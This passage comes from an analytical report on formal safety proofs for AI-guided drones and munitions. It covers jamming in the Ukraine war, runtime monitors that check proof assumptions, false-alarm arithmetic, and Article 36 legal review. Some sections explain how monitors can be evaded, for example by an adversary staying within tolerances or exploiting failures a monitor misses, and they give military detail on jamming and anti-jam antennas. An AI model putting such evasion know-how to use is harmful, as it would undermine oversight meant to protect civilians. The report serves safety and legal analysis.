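Tracking can also fail after a successful lock. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Tracking assumes that the object being followed is still the one the operator chose. The footage does not show why the drone swerved, so it is weak evidence about decoys, but an enemy who saw it would have a reason to put out more debris. A robustness proof for the image of the vehicle would not cover a view that contains a similar-looking heap. Stepanenko also notes that the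 available footage did not show Lancets attacking camouflaged targets. The drones may have been unable to find such targets, or perhaps nobody published video of those attacks.

Stepanenko's conclusion that neither side was using AI drones at scale is now out of date. The publication Trench Art reports that AI guidance for the final approach spread widely among small Ukrainian attack drones in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and largely solved the problem of jamming for both. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR in October that both countries use AI-powered drones. These accounts describe a real improvement but give no figures for how often the drones hit the object their pilots chose.

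Human supervisors may not catch the remaining errors. Ukraine says that a person must make every decision to strike, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. But a pilot who has lost the link cannot call the drone back when it drifts towards something other than its target. Stepanenko also cites reports that in 2025 Russia was testing a drone that chose its own targets and needed no approval to attack.

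### Maps, weather and better antennas

Jamming also deprives drones of satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), citing a ministry's account, reports that Ukraine's drones instead compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. This replaces the assumption that satellite signals are genuine with the assumption that the ground still looks like the stored images, which can fail when snow hides a road or shelling destroys one. Over a field of identical strips, the software might match the wrong place, and the drone would have no sign of the error.

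A proof of the drone's route would therefore need limits on how old the images may be and how much the ground may have changed. Staff could check the images' date before launch, but checking the ground would be much harder because the drone usually flies over enemy-held territory.

Developers told The Gaze that their software behaves differently depending on weather, visibility and interference. They gave no figures, so a commander can't tell how much fog is too much. A manufacturer could restrict a guarantee to clear days, but soldiers may have little choice about when to fly. In a report on drone operations in severe cold, carried by Space War, a Ukrainian named Nazariy said, "We are at war. We work in any weather." A proof limited to good weather would be of very little use to him, though it would have some value for planners who can wait.

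The best wartime measurements of jamming concern Russian glide bombs, which steer by satellite navigation, not AI. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports a study by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, whose journalists counted craters in satellite images. They compared the number of craters outside open fields with the number expected if the bombs had fallen at random. Most of the targets were presumably in tree lines and buildings, so a higher ratio of actual to expected craters suggests better aim.

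In June 2025, on one part of the front, 285 of 704 craters were outside fields, 1.3 times the 218 expected by chance. On another part, between May and July 2026, the number outside fields ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5 times that expected by chance. The journalists did not know the bombs' intended targets, and the two places may differ in ways that affect the count. The journalists attribute the improvement to better antennas, which combine several receiving elements to suppress signals from a jammer's direction. Russia increased the number of elements from four to eight, then 12, and Ukrainian intelligence reports mass production of a version with 16.

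An antenna with n elements can generally cancel jamming from at most n − 1 directions. A guarantee for a bomb with eight elements might be that the position error stays below 10 metres if there are no more than seven jammers. The bomb's manufacturer can test that in advance, but the enemy decides how many jammers to install. Texty found that accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, possibly because Ukraine was adapting its jamming. An error limit measured in May could therefore have been too low by July, even if the bomb had not changed.

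## Can a weapon detect that an assumption has failed?

A weapon can detect some failed assumptions, such as its processor exceeding an assumed temperature limit, but it cannot detect a false signal that agrees with all its other readings. An assumption monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a proof's assumptions still appear to hold. Even a good monitor may produce mostly false alarms, or raise a correct alarm too late for anyone to act.

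### What a weapon can measure, infer or never learn

Whether a weapon can check an assumption depends mainly on its instruments:

| Assumption | Can the weapon check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, temperature, computing time and hours since restart | Directly | It reads a speed sensor, a thermometer or a clock |
| At most k of any m measurements in a row are missing | Directly | It counts them |
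| Limits on wind, brake wear and sensor noise | By inference | It compares its movement or repeated readings with the model's predictions |
| Satellite signals are genuine | Sometimes | Another sensor may disagree |
| The distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres | Not with the camera alone | It would need the true distance |
| Every object in view is of a kind the designers considered | Not reliably | The network may label a new object confidently and wrongly |

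The assumption about missing measurements comes from a safety proof. Li and colleagues cite this assumption as a fully explicit sensing assumption, and few authors state one so precisely.

Constant errors are particularly hard to detect. Suppose smoke makes the armed drone's distance estimate 15 metres too long throughout its approach to the hospital. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the estimate still falls by 20 metres every second, so checking it against the drone's speed would not reveal the error. A laser rangefinder might, unless the smoke also blocks the laser. The TaxiNet monitor has a similar limit, since it receives only the network's estimates and, as Păsăreanu and colleagues note, the aircraft may have no access to its true position.

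An enemy can also avoid detection by staying within a monitor's tolerance. The inertial unit in the earlier example may be wrong by 18 metres after one minute, so a monitor that compares it with satellite navigation has to accept differences of that size. False satellite signals can go unnoticed if they pull the drone off course no faster than this.

### Checks derived from the proof's own model

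A monitor that checks only whether the property still holds would raise the alarm only after the drone had hit the hospital. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead uses a theorem prover to turn the proof's model into conditions that a computer can check at each step. The prover also proves that any step that meets these conditions fits the model.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the level and sets the inflow at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds x litres and its limit is m, the inflow f is safe until the next measurement if f ≤ (m − x)/ε. For a 100-litre tank that holds 99.5 litres and a controller that runs every second, the limit is 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

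- **The controller monitor** checks each command before the valve moves. It would reject an inflow of 0.6 litres per second. The controller can be a neural network, since the monitor examines only its commands.
- **The model monitor** compares the predicted level with the measured one. After one second at 0.3 litres per second the tank should hold 99.8 litres, so a reading of 99.95 means that the model is wrong, although nothing has spilled yet.
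- **The prediction monitor** asks whether the tank could overflow before the next check if the real flow differs from the model by up to a stated amount. If the flow may exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, the largest command it accepts is 0.4.

The model monitor may detect a deviation only after it has done harm. The prediction monitor prevents this only if the deviation stays within the stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer write that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model.

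The monitors can also allow for imperfect sensors. If the reading may be wrong by up to u litres, the controller has to act as if the tank held u litres more than the reading. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex also extends to systems whose state the sensors measure only partly. But the bound u is another assumption, and a sensor that always reads 2 litres too low would pass the model monitor's check, because its readings rise exactly as predicted.

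The armed drone's monitor can correctly detect weak brakes but do so too late. The proof assumes braking of 8 m/s², so half a second after the brakes act, the drone should have slowed from 20 m/s to 16 m/s. If it is still flying at 17 m/s, its brakes are delivering only 6 m/s². At that rate it needed 33.3 metres to stop, but in the worst case it had only 31 metres when braking began. Because the monitor cannot check the brakes until the drone uses them, a brief braking test earlier in the flight would have revealed the weakness while the crew could still call off the approach.

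Some monitors check further ahead. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes one that computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time. A verifier then checks whether the proof's conditions hold throughout that region. This gives earlier warning, but the region is only as accurate as the model used to compute it.

### Telling a changed world from bad luck

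If the model is probabilistic, a single unexpected movement is weak evidence that an assumption has failed. A gust may push the drone sideways even when the wind is within its assumed limits, so the monitor has to gather evidence over many observations.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting game to detect a failed assumption. In one example, a robot moves towards a target in small steps, and the proof assumes that it slips backwards on a quarter of them. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that slips are more common than that. If it always stakes half its money, each slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. With slips on exactly a quarter of steps, the average factor is 1, so the money doesn't grow on average.

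The alarm sounds when the money reaches 20 units. If the assumption holds, the probability that it ever sounds is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. If the robot slips on half its steps, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 32 steps. If it slips on 30% of them, reaching 20 units takes about 470 steps even with the best fixed stake.

Small changes took a long time to detect in the experiments too. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a simulated controller's commands by 5%, and three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. At 20%, every version raised an alarm in all 50 runs, but the median delay was between 1,349 and 2,264 observations, or about two to four minutes at ten observations a second. This may be soon enough for a drone that patrols for hours, but not for a missile that flies for 30 seconds.

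Detection also depends on how the monitor uses past observations. In a simulated building that lost 8% of its heating, the version that gave more weight to observations from similar states detected all 50 failures, while the other two versions detected none. All three assume that they observe the true state, so a falsified position could mislead any of them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No equation predicts the next image a weapon's camera will capture, so researchers look for signs that the network's output may be unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a monitor can check for: operating conditions outside the system's design, such as darkness for a system designed for daylight; images unlike the training data; and signs that the network is making a mistake. The paper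 studies runway detection and was written partly by engineers at Thales, the French arms and aerospace company.

A common detector of unfamiliar images works as follows:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and store the values from one of its later layers.
2. During operation, the monitor records the same values for each new image and measures their distance from the nearest stored ones.
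3. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, set for example so that 95% of familiar test images pass.

This threshold limits false alarms on familiar images to about 5%, but it does not determine how many unfamiliar images the monitor catches. If the training set contained no ambulances, an ambulance may produce nearly the same internal values as an army truck. Dario and colleagues report that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, because networks get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong. They also note that most of these detectors were built for image classification and few for object detection, which is harder and which many weapons perform.

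Statistical calibration can guarantee a limit on a monitor's false-alarm rate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots with a method called conformal prediction. In a simplified version, engineers record the highest warning score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, if it comes from the same conditions as the other 99. Li and colleagues point out that such guarantees no longer hold once the data change, so a monitor calibrated on a training range could have a much higher false-alarm rate in battle. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a failure.

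A monitor can also check a network's answers against a rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested this on a simulated car that used the YOLOv4 detector. The network had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with more than 80% confidence in at least 90% of frames. It broke this rule in 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared.

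In both missed cases, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A weapon that mistakes a civilian car for a military one would make the same kind of error, and a rule about steady confidence would not catch it. The 94% detection rate is based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The 94% figure also covers only breaches of this one rule, under conditions the researchers chose.

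### One confidence value from several monitors

A proof usually has several assumptions, so a crew might receive several warnings of different strength. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine them into one number in three steps. First, they prove the system safe under explicit assumptions and specify which combination of those assumptions is sufficient for safety. Next, they build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and adjust its outputs on recorded data so that assumptions given an 80% probability hold about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the probabilities in the same way the proof combines the assumptions.

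If the proof needs two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine the confidence values for each is to multiply them, so two values of 90% give 81%. Averaging would be dangerous because values of 99% and 5% average to 52%, even though one assumption has almost certainly failed. Multiplying them gives about 5%.

Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities treats the assumptions as independent. If two assumptions must both hold and each has a 90% probability, this does little harm, because the product is 81% and the true joint probability is always between 80% and 90%. The danger is greater if the proof needs only one of two sensors to work, each with a 90% probability. Assuming independence then gives 99%, but the true figure is 90% if the two always fail together.

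Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were in the region the proof covered. The other checked whether its last four observations fitted the equations of motion, which a jammed fin could prevent. The researchers compared moments from which the vehicle stayed safe for the next 30 seconds with moments from which it did not. The position monitor gave the safe moment the higher confidence in about 80% of such pairs, the motion monitor did so in 66%, and the product of their confidences did so in 82%. A method that learned from joint recordings of both monitors reached 92%.

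The product could still be overconfident, exceeding the actual rate of safety by an average of 18 percentage points in the worst band of confidence values. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle, but not in a second test with a simulated car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such values as an early warning rather than as the final assessment of safety.

The method also works best if broken assumptions usually lead to accidents. The underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases where its assumptions failed. But an error of 8 metres breaks the armed drone's 5-metre assumption and still lets it stop in time, so a monitor that correctly reported the failure would be warning of a danger that does not exist.

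### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a proof's assumptions fail on 1% of flights, and a monitor detects 95% of those failures but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other flights. In 10,000 flights, the assumptions fail on 100, and the monitor detects 95 of those failures. It also raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 flights, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real.

The share depends heavily on how often the assumptions fail:

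| Flights where assumptions fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Failures among flights without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 89% | 2.2% |

A crew may learn on quiet days that five alarms in six are false, but it would be badly wrong to ignore alarms once the enemy starts jamming. The table's figures also depend on the monitor always catching 95% of failures, and an enemy who studies the monitor would try to cause the kinds of failure it misses.

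Buyers should also ask whether a false-alarm rate applies to each flight or to each check. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 600 checks in a minute. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1% per check and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in that minute is 45%. The 5% limit in the betting method is more useful because it covers the whole run.

Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of flights would make about 91% of the alarms real, even if assumptions fail on only 1% of flights. Showing that a monitor is this good would take a lot of testing. Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but they calculated that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%.

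### Who receives the warning

Published tests of these monitors count alarms and delays but do not measure how people respond. Yang and Wang warn that frequent false alarms erode trust, and the figures above make that plausible. If a mistake would kill civilians, a crew could reasonably abandon an attack after an alarm that is right 16% of the time. But a crew under fire may switch the monitor off if it gives five false alarms for every real one.

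A single confidence value gives a crew little to act on. A value of 62% could mean that fog is blinding the camera and the crew might wait, or that a motor is failing and waiting would make things worse. Yang and Wang's monitor reports which rule the system broke, by how much, and which signals led to the alarm. They designed these messages mainly for other software, but a short version could warn a pilot that the processor is overheating or that the satellite and inertial positions disagree.

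Jamming may block the warning. Once the radio link is down, the pilot cannot tell whether the drone has sent no warning or its warning is not getting through. The drone could regularly report that all is well, so that silence counts as a warning. Near a front line full of jammers, however, silence would be so common that pilots might learn to ignore it.

If a check fails before launch, the crew can still cancel. These checks can cover temperature, computing time, the age of stored maps and whether the camera recognises a known object, but not smoke over the target or a jammer that the enemy switches on later.

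A warning must also reach someone who can suspend the attack, or the duty to suspend it achieves little. The Patriot crew at Dhahran, for example, never learned how many hours of running were too many. In the Tornado's case, the failed equipment was on the aircraft, where no monitor on the Patriot battery could have inspected it.

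## How should a legal weapons review treat a conditional proof?

A legal reviewer should count a conditional proof as evidence only for the conditions in which its assumptions hold. If the armed forces expect to use the weapon in other conditions, such as smoke or jamming, the reviewer should either get separate evidence for those conditions or restrict the weapon's use.

### What Article 36 requires

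Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. A reviewer can therefore find a weapon lawful in general but unlawful in particular circumstances.

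More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews, according to a 2019 estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States and Israel are not parties but review their weapons anyway, and the United States says it does so as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires every state to review its weapons. Buchan argues that states must at least review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the law of war.

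A state that buys a weapon must make its own assessment rather than simply rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review. A manufacturer's proof can therefore inform the review but not replace it. Most states keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any reviewer has received a proof about a neural network.

### Does expected use include jamming?

According to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, Article 36 requires states to judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. Buchan follows this reading.

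Suppose a manufacturer proves that a drone stays out of a forbidden area as long as its satellite navigation signals are genuine. The army plans to fly the drone near a front line where the enemy transmits false signals every day. The proof doesn't cover false signals, which are part of the drone's expected use here.

A manufacturer could reply that reviewers don't have to foresee everything. Under the commentary's reading, they need not analyse every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. And no weapon would pass if reviewers had to rule out every accident. Kwik (2025) notes in an Asser Institute paper, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, that a state would not normally reassess the legality of its rockets after a freak malfunction caused by the weather.

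That is correct, but jamming is neither misuse nor an accident. Misuse is committed by the weapon's own users, for example when they deliberately aim at a hospital. Jamming is a deliberate act by the enemy, and it can defeat a weapon whose users follow every instruction. Kwik argues that armies should assume their enemies will look for weaknesses in AI systems and exploit them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists enemy countermeasures among the conditions that may need a reviewer's particular attention, along with weather, clutter and the presence of civilians.

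The manufacturer's reply is stronger for tricks that nobody has seen yet. Boulanin and colleagues report experts' warnings that reviewers may lack relevant information because nobody can anticipate an adversary's behaviour. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a network takes it for a military vehicle. A reviewer can expect an enemy to try something of this kind without knowing which pattern of paint will work. It seems reasonable to hold reviewers responsible for the kinds of interference they have reason to expect, but not for every future version:

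| Condition | Part of expected use? |
|---|---|
| A pilot deliberately attacks a hospital | No, this is misuse |
| The enemy jams navigation on a front where jamming is common | Yes |
| Smoke covers the target | Yes, unless the army will really keep the drone on the ground |
| The enemy sets out decoys of a type it already uses | Yes |
| A component fails at a known rate | Yes, at that rate |
| A component fails in a way nobody has seen before | No, until someone discovers it |

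Expected use can also change while the weapon stays the same. A reviewer in the 1980s could reasonably have ignored the chance that a Patriot battery would run for days, but such runs became normal in the Gulf War. The Tornado's failure to answer an identification signal was foreseeable too, because the equipment had performed poorly in exercises.

### From a theorem to a legal finding

The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A proof could be relevant to either rule, but because it is a theorem about numbers, it does not establish compliance with either.

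Take a proof that a drone's tracker, once locked on, follows the same object until impact. To conclude from this that the drone can be directed at a military objective, the reviewer also has to establish that:

1. the drone runs the program that the proof describes;
2. the proof's assumptions about light, speed and the object's appearance hold in expected use;
3. the drone hits the object that its tracker follows;
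4. somebody can reliably choose a military objective for it to follow.

Engineers can supply evidence for the first three points. The fourth depends on what an object is used for and what the attacker would gain by destroying it, and a camera can't record either. A tracker that works perfectly will follow an ambulance as well as it follows a tank. If the drone chooses its own targets, the fourth point also depends on the network, but no one can define "military objective" as a range of pixel values.

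A proof about limiting effects needs a similar addition. The braking drone from the earlier example provably stops at least 6 metres from the hospital. If its warhead explodes there and throws fragments 30 metres, they will hit the hospital even though the theorem is true. To stay 30 metres away, the drone would have to start braking at an estimated distance of 64 metres instead of 40. The proof does not cover the warhead, so the reviewer has to notice the problem.

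States disagree about how much further a review should go. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states want reviewers to refuse or restrict a weapon unless they are satisfied that soldiers can follow these rules when using it. Others, including the United States, answer that soldiers can use most weapons lawfully in some circumstances and that the user is responsible for doing so.

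On the American view, a proof that holds only in clear weather might be enough to show that a weapon is not inherently indiscriminate, since soldiers can aim it properly on clear days. On the broader view, the reviewer must also ask what happens in fog. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that reviewers can separate a weapon from its use so clearly when software makes part of the targeting decision long before an attack. Their doubt is especially persuasive for conditional proofs, because engineers choose the assumptions years in advance and a commander will not know about them unless the reviewer passes them on.

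### Rejecting the proof or weighing it with other evidence

A reviewer should reject a proof that concerns the wrong property or an old version of the software, or that relies on an assumption nobody can support. The weapon may still pass review on other evidence, as weapons did before anyone offered proofs.

Rejecting every conditional proof would go too far. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a network works, even an excellent test record may be due to "more luck than judgement". A proof doesn't explain why the network works either, but within its input set it removes the worry that the testers were lucky.

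The proof can then serve as one piece of evidence, with tests to cover the conditions it leaves out. Suppose the army expects 80% of the drone's flights to be in conditions the proof covers and 20% in smoke or jamming. Testers fly 59 realistic approaches in smoke and jamming, and the drone never hits a protected building. If these flights are independent and representative, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in those conditions is below 5%. If the proof rules out failures in the other 80% of flights, the reviewer can be equally confident that the overall rate is below 1%.

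The reviewer should report both figures, because a commander who sends the drone into smoke faces a failure rate of up to 5%, not 1%. If the enemy adds jammers until 60% of flights meet smoke or jamming, the limit on the overall failure rate rises to 3%, although neither the drone nor the proof has changed.

The law sets no acceptable failure rate. Boulanin and colleagues asked whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time could pass, and some practitioners answered that it depends on the case. Some participants in the debate would compare the weapon with human soldiers, while others would tolerate fewer failures from a machine than from a person.

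The origin of the test data matters too. The Red Cross recommends independent testing, but some states consider the manufacturer's documents sufficient, and Boulanin and colleagues note that poorer states may struggle to pay for their own tests. Simulation is cheaper and can cover more situations, but it can contain the same mistakes as the proof, as happened with the truck controller that failed on the road.

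### Approving the weapon only within the proved conditions

The remaining option is to turn the proof's assumptions into limits on use. Buchan describes an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in suitable conditions. Practitioners told Boulanin and colleagues that such "yellow-lighted" approvals are becoming more common, notably for autonomous weapons.

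The assumptions usually need translating into conditions that soldiers can check. No commander can check that a distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres, so the checklist might instead require visibility of at least a kilometre and no smoke between the drone and the building. Somebody then has to show that the error stays within 5 metres whenever these conditions hold. If testers measure the largest error on each of 400 representative approaches and none exceeds 5 metres, they can be 95% confident that larger errors occur on fewer than 0.75% of approaches. That is good evidence, but it is weaker than the proof's assumption that larger errors never occur.

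A restriction can also be ignored in practice. A state could define the drone's expected use as clear weather without jamming, approve it, and send it to a front with bad weather and jamming. The reviewer can judge whether a restriction is realistic by checking that operating procedures and training include it and that troops have another weapon for foggy days. If they have none, they will probably fly the drone in fog, which makes fog part of its expected use even if the approval excludes it.

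Engineers can build some limits into the design. Buchan cites the view that a weapon's legality may depend on construction changes that make certain uses impossible. For example, engineers could program the drone not to launch if a pre-launch check fails. Jamming may start after launch, so the approval should also specify what the drone does then, such as breaking off the attack. Buchan also suggests restrictions such as using a system only for defence or keeping it under direct human control throughout. Requiring direct human control would bar a drone that loses its radio link from completing the attack.

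The best treatment will usually combine restrictions with tests. The restrictions keep the weapon out of conditions where nobody has good evidence, and the tests cover conditions that soldiers cannot avoid.

### When an approval needs another look

Any approval based on a conditional proof depends on facts that can change. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, addresses this in a clause that Kwik quotes. Under that clause, an earlier approval does not cover a weapon variant if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. These factors closely resemble the assumptions of a proof. New jamming can therefore require another review of a variant even if its algorithms have not changed.

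Scholars disagree about what Article 36 requires after a weapon enters service. Buchan thinks that a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's legal obligations calls for a new review, but that continuous review is unnecessary. Boulanin and colleagues add new information about a weapon's performance or effects as an accepted reason for another review. Kwik proposes that reviews always be provisional and that armies actively collect data from operations, but concedes that the treaty's wording hardly supports a continuing duty.

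Kwik illustrates the problem with an invented case. Autonomous drones kill several civilians because their network misreads a pattern on traditional clothing when it is seen from one particular angle. Extensive testing had missed the error. The drones have not changed since their approval, so a rule that requires a new review only after modifications would not apply. Kwik suggests that reviewers could respond by banning the drones from regions where people wear such clothing.

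A conditional proof strengthens the case for another review here. If the approval assumed that local clothing doesn't affect the network, the deaths show that this assumption is false, and the reviewer can no longer rely on the argument for approval. Writing the assumptions down also helps soldiers in the field know what to report. But Kwik expects a formal re-review to take longer than the month in which the hypothetical deaths occur, so commanders would need authority to stop using the drones at once.

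Frequent software updates make this harder. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing a retrained model can take longer than building its successor. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review happens during development. A lawyer who knows that the army expects jamming could tell engineers before they spend a year on a proof that assumes there will be none. However, companies could ignore the advice, and the same adviser should probably not decide later whether the proof's assumptions were adequate.

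### American and British policy in December 2026

Wood and Hamilton distinguish three American processes that draw on the same evidence. The legal review assesses whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully. Senior officials separately review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, before development and again before fielding. Testing establishes what the weapon can do.

The 2023 version of the directive requires testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. A proof that assumes genuine satellite signals cannot satisfy this requirement by itself. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within its limits of time and area, the directive requires it to break off or request operator input. That requirement could become a property to prove. In urgent military need, the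 deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and Manual 5000.102, on validating the models and simulations that testers use. The equations in a proof are also a model, so a reviewer could reasonably expect them to be validated in a similar way, including by comparison with real flights.

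The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon met this deadline. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still described the directive's review as current. Anyone preparing a legal review should check which version applies.

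The memorandum requires military AI to be both reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which is close to what a conditional proof establishes. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A proof about the intended conditions provides no evidence of how the system performs outside them.

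Congress may write some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included them in its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The draft would codify the directive's review process and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. It would also require records of how systems select targets and create a central collection of failures and near misses, which could help reviewers discover false assumptions. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so the provisions could change.

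The same office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, while the Pentagon is trying to field weapons faster. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A November memo aims to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Neither initiative abolishes legal review, and faster purchasing doesn't have to weaken testing. But a hurried official may be tempted to accept a proof instead of testing the weapon against a skilled opponent, because reading the proof takes less time.

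Britain is a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it directly. In statements that Buchan quotes, the Ministry of Defence commits to reviewing a weapon even if another state has already done so, and to reviewing it again after any change in its "use or capability". Moving a drone from a quiet border to a heavily jammed front would seem to be a change in use, even with identical software. The ministry's general policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part appeared in November 2024. It covers managing AI risks throughout a system's life, in weapons and elsewhere, and complements the legal review.

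### What the assumption file should contain

A reviewer can use a proof only if its assumptions are written so that lawyers, engineers and soldiers can all check them. The review file should first state the exact property in ordinary words and in mathematics, then identify the network file that the verifier analysed, the verifier and its settings, the number format, the compiled program, the libraries and the processor. A digital fingerprint of each software file would let an inspector confirm that the drone carries the same version.

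The main part of the file should give every assumption its own entry. For the braking drone, with invented evidence and owners, it might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance error at most 5 m | 400 approaches in clear weather, none in smoke | Sensor team | At 15 m, hits at up to 8 m/s |
| Speed at most 20 m/s | Flights with a strong tailwind | Flight-control team | At 25 m/s, hits at up to 12 m/s |
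| Delay at most 0.2 s | Timing tests on the drone's own chip in a hot enclosure | Software team | At 0.6 s, hits at up to 5.7 m/s |
| Braking at least 8 m/s² | Flights with a full warhead and a cold battery | Airframe team | At 6 m/s², hits at up to 5.3 m/s |
| Drone detects the building before the estimate falls to 40 m | Flights over open ground only | Mission planners | If first seen at an estimated 30 m, hits at up to 8 m/s |
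| Program and chip match the proof | Fingerprints and comparison of outputs | Configuration manager | Proof does not apply to this drone |

The owner is the person or office that must keep the evidence up to date and warn users when it no longer holds. Without an owner, everyone may assume someone else is checking. In this example, the reviewer can see that nobody has tested the sensor in smoke or flown the drone over hills, and can then order more tests or prohibit flights in those conditions.

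The last column treats each failure separately, so the file should also include the underlying formula to let a reviewer calculate the combined effect of several failures. If part of the evidence is secret, the file can name an official who has checked it, but the users still need to know the resulting limit.

Commanders need a much shorter version that lists only the conditions they can observe, what to do if one fails, and whom to tell. Limits should be numbers wherever possible. A limit of 20 hours would have helped the Patriot crew at Dhahran more than a warning about "very long run times".

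A good file would also speed up later reviews by showing which work must be repeated after a change. If the manufacturer replaces the drone's processor, engineers must repeat the timing tests and the comparison of outputs, but the braking tests remain valid. If it retrains the network, engineers need a new proof and new measurements of the distance error. If the enemy introduces a new kind of smoke, the sensor team must return to the test range, even though the software and the chip are unchanged.

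## Who answers for an attack made after the assumptions failed?

A state is responsible if its forces neglected feasible precautions, but carelessness alone is usually not enough to make a commander guilty of a crime. A conditional proof can help show that the attackers took care, but its written assumptions can also show that they had been warned of a danger. No court appears to have ruled on a formal proof about a neural network in a weapon, so any view of how a court would treat one rests on analogy, mostly with cases about faulty intelligence and conventional weapons.

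### What an attacker must do

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions that attackers must take to spare civilians. Four of its duties matter most for a weapon with a conditional proof:

| Duty | Question for a commander with an armed drone |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | Is the vehicle it will strike really an army truck? |
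| Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods | Would another weapon be safer this close to a hospital? |
| Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | How likely is the drone to hit the hospital, and how many people are inside? |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that civilian harm would be excessive | What has changed since launch? |

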